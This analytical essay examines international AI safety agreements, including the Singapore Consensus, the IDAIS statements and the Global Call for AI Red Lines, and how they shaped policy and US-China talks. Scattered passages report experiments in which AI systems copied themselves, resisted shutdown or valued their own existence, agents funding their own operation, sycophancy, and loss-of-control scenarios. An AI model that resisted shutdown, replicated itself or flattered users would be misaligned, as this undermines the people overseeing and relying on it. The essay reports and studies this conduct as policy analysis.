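*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) observes that people who disagree about an abstraction usually move to something more particular. The US Sentencing Commission did this when it wrote guidelines for sentencing federal crimes. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by severity, and there was no good evidence on how much small differences in punishment deter crime, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average of what judges had done in the past. The Singapore drafters made a similar choice when they worked from existing research agendas, so they did not need a shared theory of how AI might go wrong. But they may have inherited those agendas' blind spots, just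 as Sunstein warns that the commission's guidelines may have preserved past ignorance or prejudice.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein notes that almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. The Beijing red line against AI systems "unduly" increasing their power is such an agreement, because two signatories could accept it and judge the same agent differently. A research project is more specific. If scientists agree to test whether removing texts about pathogens from a model's training data makes the model safer, they mostly know what they have agreed to do.

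People can support the same research for very different reasons. A company may want customers to trust its product, an official may want to prevent a terrorist attack, and a scientist may fear human extinction. Disagreement about the danger can even become a reason for research. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible may want better tests because they expect the results to confirm this, while a more worried colleague may want the same tests because they expect them to reveal a problem.

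### A worked example

Suppose two researchers agree that a certain AI disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. One is doubtful and puts its probability at 0.1%, so her expected loss is 1 unit. The other is worried and puts it at 20%, so his expected loss is 200 units.

They consider a research programme that costs 0.02 units and cuts the risk by 5%, and a pause in AI development that costs 5 units and halves the risk. An action is worth taking if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

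*probability × share of the risk removed × harm > cost*

| | Research programme | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.02 | 5 |
| Expected harm prevented, according to the doubtful researcher | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm prevented, according to the worried researcher | 10 | 100 |
| Lowest probability of disaster at which it is worthwhile | 0.04% | 1% |

One researcher puts the probability of the disaster at 0.1% and the other at 20%. Both support the research programme because it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.04%, so they can agree on it without settling their disagreement about the danger. Only the more worried researcher supports the pause, and to agree on that they would have to settle whether the probability is above or below 1%.

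The agreement depends on the research being cheap. If the same programme cost 0.1 units, the doubtful researcher would oppose it, because she thinks it prevents only 0.05 units of harm. A modest list of research topics is therefore easier to agree on than the demand in the Ditchley and Beijing statements that developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Someone who thought the probability was only 0.01% would not support even the cheap programme.

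The example also leaves out real researchers' financial interest, since they usually do not pay for research programmes and some of them receive the money. It is therefore unsurprising when a conference of scientists concludes that governments and companies should fund more science. Support from company staff and officials is more informative because their employers might have to pay, though the contributors to the Singapore Consensus spoke only for themselves.

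### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety research also improves AI systems in other ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a technique that can improve both safety and performance. If such research speeds up the development of dangerous systems, the researchers in the example may be wrong that it reduces the risk at all. A programme that removed 5% of the risk but added 6% by speeding up AI would be a bad choice for both of them, whatever probability they started from.

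How much joint research improves AI capabilities depends on the topic. A method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model would probably not make any model more capable. Evaluations mostly measure abilities, although developers may treat a difficult new test as a target. Bucknall and colleagues add that if a project's side effects are dangerous enough, a country may have reason not to pursue it even alone. In that case, avoiding international cooperation would not solve the problem.

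This reply works well for research on claim verification, but less well for training AI to follow instructions, because that training also improves the product. Blomquist and colleagues note that some important safety measures may advance AI's capabilities or require advanced AI to work. A rule against all research with such side effects would exclude some of the most useful safety work. Scientists have to judge these projects one by one, and a researcher who doubts the danger will often accept fewer side effects for the sake of safety than one who is worried about it.

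### Secrets and sabotage

Officials may worry more about what a rival learns or does while the two countries work together. To estimate how much damage AI-enabled attacks could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers might need to describe the grid to their foreign partners. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips would also see how the owner protects it. If the two countries develop a device for checking compliance with an agreement, one of them might build in a hidden way to cheat.

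Bucknall and colleagues reply that partners can limit what they show each other. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow foreign observation flights over their territory. The aircraft carry only approved sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. Partners could guard against hidden backdoors by publishing the design of a verification system and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

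These precautions can deal with many of the technical risks, but they do not create the political will to use them. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, even though its rules on sensors were still in place. Universities also need better guidance. According to Bucknall and colleagues, existing rules ask researchers to check whether their partners are on sanctions lists or have military links, but rarely cover the risks of specific technologies. A professor who follows them carefully might still not realise that an elicitation method is more sensitive than a risk threshold.

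### Whether easy agreement crowds out hard decisions

Research may also be popular because it lets everyone avoid the question of whether to slow AI down. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, as a way for people worried about present harms and those worried about more distant ones to support the same measures. It describes such agreements as a stopgap and warns that one reached too early may end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy.

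After costs, the research is worth about 10 units to the worried researcher in the example, and the pause is worth 95. He loses by signing the research agenda if that makes a pause less likely by more than about 10.5 percentage points. The doubtful researcher doesn't face this risk, because she does not want the pause.

So far, the scientists who agreed on research have kept asking for more than research. Several members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had also signed IDAIS statements that call for binding rules. Research could also help with harder decisions. If new tests convinced the doubtful researcher that the probability of disaster was 2% instead of 0.1%, she would support the pause too.

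This reply is only partly convincing, because governments choose which documents to act on. An official who wants to avoid a fight with the AI industry can fund a few studies from the Singapore list and say that the government is waiting for the results. The danger could also arrive before the research is finished. *Bridging the Gap* recommends incompletely theorized agreements where action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. If scientists expect research to settle the dispute about loss of control, they should treat their agreement as temporary. Before each major study, they could write down which results would lead the doubtful to support stricter measures and which would lead the worried to accept looser ones.

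## What the documents leave out or leave vague

Scientists can agree on research while putting off the question of whether to slow AI down. The drafters of the joint documents have also put off other disputes by leaving a subject out or by choosing words that people with opposing views can accept. An omission alone does not show that anyone objected to the subject, which may have been outside the document's purpose or the participants' expertise.

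### How drafters avoid a dispute

The simplest way to leave a question open is to exclude its subject. Tegmark and colleagues limited the 2025 Singapore Consensus to technical research, "excluding AI policy research", and Casper and Mindermann call policy research "out of scope" in the 2026 edition. The contributors therefore never had to agree on who should license a model or who should pay when it causes damage. But Casper and Mindermann write in their conclusion that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient", and that market incentives failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had known how to mitigate for years. They want stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Disagreement would start over whether to use fines, liability or licensing, and they do not choose between these.

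Drafters can also define a term for one document only. The 2025 drafters made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others. The 2026 edition drops that sentence, though a note under the glossary still limits the definitions to that report. Such definitions are harmless for most terms, but "alignment" raises the political question of whose intentions an AI should follow. Both editions say that much current research uses the word to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They also give a common definition in which the intentions are those of the system's creators or operators. Under that definition, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a forbidden political subject is aligned if its operator intended it to refuse. A government that censors and one that does not could therefore both support alignment research without noticing that they want different things from it.

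The signatories of the IDAIS statement from Venice disagreed about when AI would surpass human intelligence, and they left the timing vague. They wrote that experts expect it "in the coming decades" and that many expect it "imminently". Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both sign that sentence. The signatories also asked states to prepare "regardless of their development timescale", so they could agree that preparation is necessary without agreeing on a date.

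The disagreement over when superhuman AI will arrive still affects what should be done first. The Venice signatories want national authorities as an initial step, verification standards "over time" and a regime to prevent potentially catastrophic models "in the longer term", but they give no dates. This sequence is sensible if superhuman AI is decades away, but if it is two years away, the most important step comes last and probably too late. The signatories also wrote that catastrophic risks could arrive "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with leaving prevention to the longer term.

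A fourth device is to state a duty without saying who will enforce it. The Venice signatories write that "we need an international body" to bring national AI safety authorities together. Futurism pointed out that they do not say whether it would belong to an existing organisation such as the United Nations. Inside the UN, the body could include nearly every country but might take years to agree on anything. A few willing states could set up a separate body quickly without the United States or China. The signatories also write that "we should set early-warning thresholds", where "we" could mean scientists, governments or companies. Casper and Mindermann are similarly unclear when they propose infrastructure to give "external authorities" more information about the models companies use only internally. A company might share this information with its own regulator but not with a foreign inspector.

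Futurism also called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. This is a little unfair about what the risks are, because the signatories name loss of control and malicious use and refer readers to the Beijing red lines. But Futurism is right about how the risks might come about. The signatories do not describe how people might lose control of an AI system, so a reader who doubts that this could happen has no argument to assess.

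Finally, drafters can criticise a practice without saying who is responsible. Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have "revised their safety frameworks when prior risk thresholds have been crossed", but they do not name the companies. The charge is serious, because a threshold is of little use if a company changes it on reaching it. Casper and Mindermann do name OpenAI when they describe the flattery its tests missed, but OpenAI had reported that failure itself, which made it easier to mention in a document its staff had helped to write.

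### The missing passage on loss of control

In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that there was "a lack of expert consensus" on how likely loss of control is. They reported broad agreement that AI at the time could not cause it, but very different opinions about the next several years, and they saw this disagreement as a reason to do more research. They also quoted a statement, signed by heads of AI companies and leading researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

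The main report of the 2026 edition omits both the passage on disagreement and the quotation about extinction. In the corresponding section, Casper and Mindermann still write that current AI is not capable enough to cause a loss of control, and they describe the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They are describing uncertainty, which is different from disagreement. Ten experts who all put a risk between 1% and 50% are uncertain but agree. If five are sure it is below 1% and five are sure it is above 50%, they disagree, and a policymaker should want to know why.

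Casper and Mindermann cite new evidence from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, resisted shutdown or improved the software around them. They caution that these experiments concern separate abilities and do not show that present systems could escape control altogether.

Casper and Mindermann also describe two ways of losing control that the 2025 section did not discuss. First, people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents. They mention Conway and Moltbook, two projects that they think show how far this has already gone, with agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Second, people might lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This could happen without any engineer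 making a mistake, so better tests of individual models might not prevent it.

Casper and Mindermann treat probability as a question for research. In the section on control, they call for work on the "likelihood and imminence" of loss of control. In the section on resilience, they ask how plausible and how near an "intelligence explosion" is, in which AI would speed up AI research so much that society could not manage the result. Sceptics and pessimists can both support these studies without the document having to state either side's opinion.

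The changes do not all favour one side, which makes it less likely that somebody negotiated the passage away. A sceptic would have wanted to keep the statement that experts disagree and might have objected to "invasive species", while a pessimist would have wanted to keep the reference to extinction. Casper and Mindermann also reorganised the whole document and dropped other passages that have no obvious political meaning. For example, the 2025 edition claimed that widely used AI systems placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being. The matching section in 2026 does not repeat this claim, perhaps because the evidence did not convince everyone.

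An official who reads only the 2026 edition learns that scientists have credible fears, but not how many share them or that some experts considered loss of control implausible a year earlier. If that official later hears a prominent scientist dismiss the risk, they might conclude that the whole document was one-sided.

The 2026 document also replaces the 2025 heading "AGI and ASI control problem" with one that refers to "highly capable AI systems". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far beyond human level. The 2026 glossary still defines both terms. The new heading includes systems that fall short of AGI, which staff already need to control. But it is less clear, since a reader could take "highly capable" to mean the model on sale today or something far more powerful.

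### Five subjects that divide governments or companies

The Venice statement and the main reports of the two Singapore editions contain little on any of the five subjects that rival governments and competing companies are especially likely to disagree about.

| Subject | Venice, 2024 | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the release of open-weight models | No separate rule | Research on resistance to tampering | Benefits and risks side by side; tests before release |
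| Military AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly; one proposed test concerns autonomous drones |
| State surveillance and censorship | Nothing | Privacy as one topic for impact studies | The same, and chips that protect users' privacy |
| A halt to superintelligence | A long-term regime against models that could cause a global catastrophe | Research on controlling it | Research on how near an intelligence explosion is |
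| Export controls on AI chips | Nothing | Tracking of "legal and illegal" chips | Much the same |

Casper and Mindermann avoid a general rule on open-weight models. They write that letting anyone download some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. They call the wide spread of open-weight models "inevitable" and focus mainly on how to live with it. They want developers to test, before release, what happens when someone deliberately retrains a model for harm, but do not say what a developer should do if the retrained model is dangerous.

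The scientists who met in London a month before the 2026 Singapore conference had answered that question for cyberattacks by asking developers to delay wider access. Some of them also worked on the Singapore text, so its lack of an answer does not mean that they had no view. Two facts could explain the omission. The Singapore drafters had excluded policy, which includes a recommendation to delay, and the contributors included staff of Meta and Alibaba, which have both released open-weight models. The published documents do not show which mattered more.

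The limit to general-purpose AI partly explains the silence on military AI, since it excludes software built only to guide a missile. But it still covers a language model that helps officers choose targets or plan supplies. Casper and Mindermann come closest to the subject when they suggest that researchers use simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could help "many actors" use and misuse autonomous drones. They seem more worried about such drones spreading to new groups than about the armies that already have them. There was also a practical reason to avoid the subject, because in 2023 Guest and colleagues had advised organisers of dialogues like IDAIS not to dwell on military uses. However, the advice was meant for those dialogues, and nobody has said that the Singapore drafters followed it.

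The drafters discuss monitoring at length, but mainly as a way of keeping people safe. They want companies to find users who are planning crimes or whose mental health is at risk. A government could use the same methods to find dissidents, but neither Singapore edition discusses this. When Casper and Mindermann write about AI and political power, they warn that AI systems may gain influence over governments, but they don't mention governments using AI to gain more control over their citizens.

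The 2026 edition is better on privacy in one respect. Tegmark and colleagues had described chips that let a data centre's owner know what customers run and could block a job that failed an authentication check. Casper and Mindermann instead describe chips that can prove chosen facts about a job while hiding the rest unless the customer decides to share it. This protects customers from surveillance by the owner, but chips that can only prove facts about a job will not stop anyone from running a dangerous system.

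Both Singapore editions propose research on tracking how AI chips are distributed, and the phrase "legal and illegal" is their closest reference to export controls. Neither edition says which law makes a chip illegal. A chip smuggled into China against American rules is illegal under US law, but the Chinese government does not have to treat it as illegal. A contributor from either country could read the sentence as referring to thieves and terrorists rather than to export controls.

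In 2025 the drafters called for research on tracking techniques and on "gathering intelligence" about chips. The 2026 edition has more contributors from Chinese companies and state bodies, and it no longer mentions intelligence. Those contributors may have had the reference removed. An editor may also have simply shortened the sentence, since the drafters merged the passage with one on cloud computing and rewrote most of it. Without testimony from a participant, both explanations are guesses.

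### What drafters have said about their choices

The Singapore drafters aimed to collect points of broad consensus, which implies that they left out subjects on which the contributors were deeply divided. We cannot tell from that aim which subjects these were, and it also allows for subjects that nobody cared enough about to oppose.

Casper and Mindermann are more specific about whose views may be missing. They acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the report, in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Someone in a country with no AI industry might put jobs or dependence on foreign technology ahead of control over frontier models. If the report omits such concerns, it is probably because people from such countries did not help write it.

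The most direct exchange about a single omission concerns the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is outside both series. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025. Its signatories ask governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The examples of possible red lines on the organisers' website include autonomous weapons, self-replication and the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but not superintelligence.

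In an online discussion, a reader asked whether the organisers had needed to avoid superintelligence to win over the signatories. The reader thought it should be the most important red line, because bans on particular weapons or uses might not restrain a system that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. One of the organisers replied that red lines should also cover the systems that come before superintelligence, and that the organisers had included the line on self-improvement for this reason. The organiser gave a technical reason for the choice but did not say whether some signatories would have refused to sign otherwise.

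The reader was not satisfied, with good reason. AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so a ban on self-improvement would need a limit on how much of this is allowed. If it covered only fully autonomous research, a company could comply by having an employee approve every step without reading it. The reader suggested measuring how well AI agents run small businesses or manage software projects over a long period, and setting the limit at a certain level of ability. This would be easier to test, but like the limits on ability in the Beijing list, it would rule out useful software.

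The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". By that definition, a halt to superintelligence cannot be a red line as long as one powerful state wants to build it, however dangerous superintelligence might be. The organisers' description is good evidence that they chose their examples partly because states might agree on them. The scientists in Venice and Singapore faced a similar problem, but they have made no such statement, so it would be wrong to assume they did the same.

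### Texts that ask for more

More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations signed the Global Call. The signatories include at least seven of the fourteen members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee: Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Tegmark, Xue Lan, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. These seven had publicly asked for an enforceable international agreement before they worked on the Singapore document, which does not ask for one. For them at least, the omission reflects the document's purpose and who else had to accept it.

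Company staff also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. No large American developer signed as an organisation. The Chinese organisations that signed include the Beijing Academy of AI and Z.ai, as the developer Zhipu AI is known abroad. So Chinese scientists and at least one Chinese company were willing to support binding limits on AI in general terms.

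The signatories did not have to agree on what the limits should be. The organisers say that they do not endorse any specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. They also warn that the answers on their website may not represent every signatory's views. So Yao's signature is not evidence that he supports a ban on mass surveillance, even though the website gives this as an example of a red line.

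The Beijing statement describes five red lines but sets no deadline. The Global Call does set one, although it does not list what would be prohibited. Its organisers outline who could enforce the rules: a treaty would harmonise them, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would check compliance. A government could therefore support either text without accepting a particular prohibition by a particular date.

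The organisers' examples also show that governments have already accepted wording on subjects that the scientists avoid. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. A joint statement by scientists could therefore have repeated either point without going beyond what their governments had said. But the UNESCO recommendation is not binding, so a state may give up little by agreeing to it, which probably made it easier to accept.

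According to the organisers, six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The same campaign convened all six workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than "independently" suggests. The list does include autonomous weapons, so diplomats and researchers will discuss military AI when somebody puts it on the agenda. It leaves out mass surveillance, even though the organisers use that as an example.

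The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much firmer on the subject that the Global Call avoids. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao signed, but the chief executives of the leading American developers did not. Nobody has specified how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would count them. This vagueness would work against the developers, since the prohibition would stay in place until someone showed that the conditions had been met.

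The Statement could be this firm partly because it was a petition, so its drafters did not need wording that company staff and officials from rival governments could accept. A firm petition and a mild conference report can therefore come from the same scientists in the same year. The petition is a better guide to what Yao or Bengio thinks about superintelligence, while the report shows what they and a company researcher can both accept.

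### Do vague commitments become firmer?

One view is that a vague agreement commits its signatories to little or nothing. If a developer and its critic both support a ban on AI that "unduly" increases its own power, they may have agreed on the word but not on which increases it rules out. The developer can then present its signature as proof of responsibility without changing what it does. Vague agreement may even do harm, because officials who believe that scientists have settled a question have less reason to ask them to settle it.

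The other view is that a vague text can be a first step, which people tighten later. Governments did tighten the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. It at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, but within three years governments had agreed to phase them out. However, the Protocol was specific about which chemicals it covered and how much countries had to cut, and it required governments to review the limits regularly in the light of new science. A weak but specific limit is easier to tighten than vague wording, because everyone can see what the next step would be.

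Later texts by AI scientists offer some evidence for both views:

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Beijing, 2024: attacks causing "serious" losses | London, 2026: legally binding thresholds and delayed access | Firmer |
| Incentives for developers | Singapore, 2025: technical solutions are not enough | Singapore, 2026: markets failed to prevent known problems | Firmer |
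| Red lines | Singapore, 2025: research on technical red lines | Singapore, 2026: research on red lines that people can apply | Almost none |
| Safety spending | Ditchley and Beijing: at least a third of research budgets | Shanghai, 2025: no share | Weaker |
| Chips | Singapore, 2025: may block unauthorised work | Singapore, 2026: prove facts about the work | Weaker enforcement, more privacy |
| Likelihood of losing control | Singapore, 2025: experts disagree | Singapore, 2026: a question for research | Less informative |

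The organisers of the Global Call have also reworked two of the Beijing lines. They name kinds of cyberattack that no released agent should be able to carry out, such as an autonomous attack from start to finish on well-defended critical infrastructure. This would be easier to test for than the Beijing wording, "serious financial losses". They also drop the Beijing requirement of human "assistance" in self-replication and ask only for explicit human authorisation, so a system that copies itself on command would no longer cross the line. But they limit the ban on self-improvement to systems that can improve themselves "significantly", which is also undefined.

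Different groups wrote these statements, so comparing them is only a rough test of whether agreements become firmer. The clearest progress is on cyberattacks, where scientists could point to a specific danger that both the US and Chinese governments wanted protection from. The red line on AI systems that seek power is harder to tighten because the danger is less definite. The spending demand was the only one with a number, and it became less firm when that number was dropped.

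Vague wording can become firmer in later statements, but nothing in the documents ensures that it will. A scientist who accepts a weak sentence in the hope of strengthening it later is taking a risk, especially if the danger may arrive before the next meeting. The organisers could reduce that risk with little effort by listing in each new statement the earlier demands that the signatories kept, changed or dropped, with a sentence on why. Nobody would have to reveal who had argued for what. Readers could then tell whether scientists had abandoned a demand or an editor had cut it for length.

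## What the documents have changed in law, company practice and research

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the hosts' announcement of the Venice statement in September 2024, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. If he was right, the statements had begun to shape law within a year of the first dialogue, although they have no legal force.

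Zhang was well placed to know, since he was one of the four scientists who started the dialogues, and the group had presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials six months earlier. But he was praising his own project in its hosts' press release, and he did not name a policy that readers could check.

The best evidence that a statement influenced a law or policy would be a citation of it in the text. An official's word that a statement was useful is weaker evidence, because officials tend to be polite about meetings they attended. A policy that merely resembles a statement proves little, since the idea may have come from somewhere else. A policy that rejects what the scientists asked for shows no influence.

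### Chinese frameworks

Zhang may have meant China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in which a national standards committee lists the risks of AI and recommends precautions. He cannot have meant the second version, which came out in September 2025, a year after he spoke. The first came out on 9 September 2024, just after the Venice dialogue ended, so only the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements could have influenced it.

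The 2025 version of the framework pays more attention to the danger of people losing control of AI, a central worry at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. The meeting may have influenced this change, but other sources may have too. The International AI Safety Report, which had a Chinese nominee on its panel, covered the same danger in January 2025, and China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. A reference to IDAIS in the framework, or a drafter's account of using a statement, would be much better evidence of IDAIS's influence.

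The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is a closer match. It combines red lines with early-warning indicators, as the Venice signatories had done ten months earlier. Concordia AI's chief executive also signed the Shanghai statement that July, so direct borrowing is plausible. But a laboratory and a non-profit wrote it, so no developer has to follow it.

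A lack of citations does not refute Zhang, because officials seldom cite their sources and private advice leaves no public trace. But policies are public, so someone who knew which policy had drawn on IDAIS could name it without revealing what anyone said in a closed meeting.

### Ideas that came from the companies

Some company practices resemble the statements because the scientists took them from the companies. In the Venice text printed in Noema, the signatories write that early-warning thresholds build on "the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies". Anthropic had published the first of these policies in September 2023, a month before the first dialogue. A developer that sets capability thresholds today may therefore be following Anthropic rather than the scientists. Similarly, a company practice that matches the Singapore documents may not have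 come from them, because their drafters worked from companies' research agendas in 2025 and from the companies' published practices for agents in 2026.

Outside evaluation also predates the dialogues, since METR's staff tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2023. METR's later reviews of Anthropic come close to the independent audits that the Venice signatories wanted, because outsiders saw internal evidence. But the signatories asked states to make audits compulsory, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decide what they see and when they leave.

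Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which implies that developers do not always use what researchers already know. They give no number in their summary, so their judgement does not show how large the problem is. But it does suggest that a research agenda could meet all its scientific goals and still change little in the companies.

### Laws that went another way

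The United States government has adopted weaker versions of some of the scientists' demands and rejected others. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, officials use a classified process to designate certain powerful models. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but the order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval.

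The order also does not specify what officials should find out in those 30 days, beyond whether the model belongs in the designated group. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate agency, has agreements to evaluate models before release. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, shortly before the Venice meeting, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the access under the order will be used for these evaluations. If it is not, the government could receive a dangerous model a month early without ever testing it.

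European law is closer to what the scientists wanted. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the European Parliament had already voted for rules on such models in June 2023, four months before the first dialogue, so the idea didn't come from the statements. They could have influenced the details. Bengio, for example, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for these models, which gave him a direct way to bring in the scientists' proposals, though he could have made the same suggestions if IDAIS had never existed.

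The EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay affects the scientists' main demands less than it might seem.

| What the scientists asked for | Nearest measure in 2026 | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of powerful models | US officials designate such models | Developers can decline to give access |
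| Audits required by the state | Agreements between a US agency and five developers | Voluntary testing |
| Expert approval before release | None under the US order | Ruled out as a requirement |
| An international body of safety authorities | A UN forum, and an organisation proposed by China | Neither is a body of regulators |

By July 2026, 29 countries had agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states, first met in Geneva that same month. It has a mandate for only one more session, so it cannot do the continuous work that the Venice signatories had in mind.

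The preparations for Geneva may help explain why the scientists' demands have made slow progress. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. The scientists are therefore asking governments to act on safety when many of them give higher priority to building that capacity.

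Experts at a closed discussion on these summits did think that international meetings were converging on the same risks. They partly credited the International AI Safety Report and a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Their remarks are anonymous, so some of them may have worked on one of the reports, but similar testimony about IDAIS would still strengthen the case that it had influence. Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither report recommends policies, and the panel's reason was that doing so might make its evidence look political. Bengio may have influenced governments more through these reports than through statements proposing extensive action.

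### Where the Singapore Consensus has gone

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has promoted the Singapore Consensus by name, but her own government organised it. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, panellists had to name their priorities for the coming year. Teo chose updating the Consensus and improving tools for testing AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore published the new edition five months later.

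Teo also said that a small country cannot dictate the design of systems that others build, but it can turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to the distance that aircraft must keep from one another at a runway, which authorities set only after long research and simulation. The Consensus belongs to an early stage of that process, because it lists the research but sets no standards. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, added on the same panel that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them.

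Officials at IMDA hoped in 2025 that the Consensus would give South-East Asian governments a common language and a research roadmap. Their paper, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, also describes regional guides to AI governance and a contest in which experts from several Asian countries attacked models to find their weaknesses. Both predate the paper, so they show what Singapore was doing anyway.

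The effect on research funding is harder to see. Casper and Mindermann write that Singapore organised the 2026 conference to drive public and private investment in safety research, and they hope the result "can inform research funding". They also report that revenues from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, so safety budgets would have to grow very fast to keep their share. Their summary does not mention any grant programme that followed from the 2025 edition. A call for proposals that cited the Consensus would be evidence of an effect, and a funder paying for a topic it had previously ignored would be stronger evidence.

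National institutes have also tested models together on subjects that the Consensus lists, as in the Singapore–Korea study of agents that leak data. However, the international network of these institutes ran its first joint test in November 2024, five months before the first Singapore conference. The contributors in 2026 included staff of the institutes and officials from the EU's AI Office and India's ministry of electronics and IT. Such officials might take ideas from the conference back to their offices, or get the conference to list what their offices were already doing.

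The documents' influence is clearer in research on self-replication. Nine months after the Beijing meeting, the group at Fudan University claimed in a paper's title that AI systems had surpassed the "self-replicating red line". Other researchers had tested replication before the meeting, but the idea of a red line gave the Fudan result its significance. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus cited experiments of this kind, and its contributors included Xudong Pan of the Fudan group and a member of Palisade Research, which ran the hacking test.

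### Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments did little to build on their 2024 agreement about human control of nuclear weapons until May 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

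This was very close to what the scientists in London had asked for a month earlier. But the scientists and the governments were both reacting to Anthropic's recent decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release because hackers could exploit it, and officials could see why that was alarming without scientists' advice. The case that the scientists influenced the governments would be stronger if the governments had also adopted a less obvious proposal, such as the London one to delay the release of models above a cyber threshold.

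The first talks in the US-China AI dialogue took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions a scientists' statement. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry says it respects the American wording.

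The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories proposed, but it lacks the plans for what to do after an incident is reported. Someone also has to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

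Triolo also points out that neither government can pass on an incident it has not heard about. Each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

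Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues had judged best practices one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on and evaluations one of the harder ones. An exchange on testing methods falls between the two, and could break down if one side asks how the other draws out a model's most dangerous abilities.

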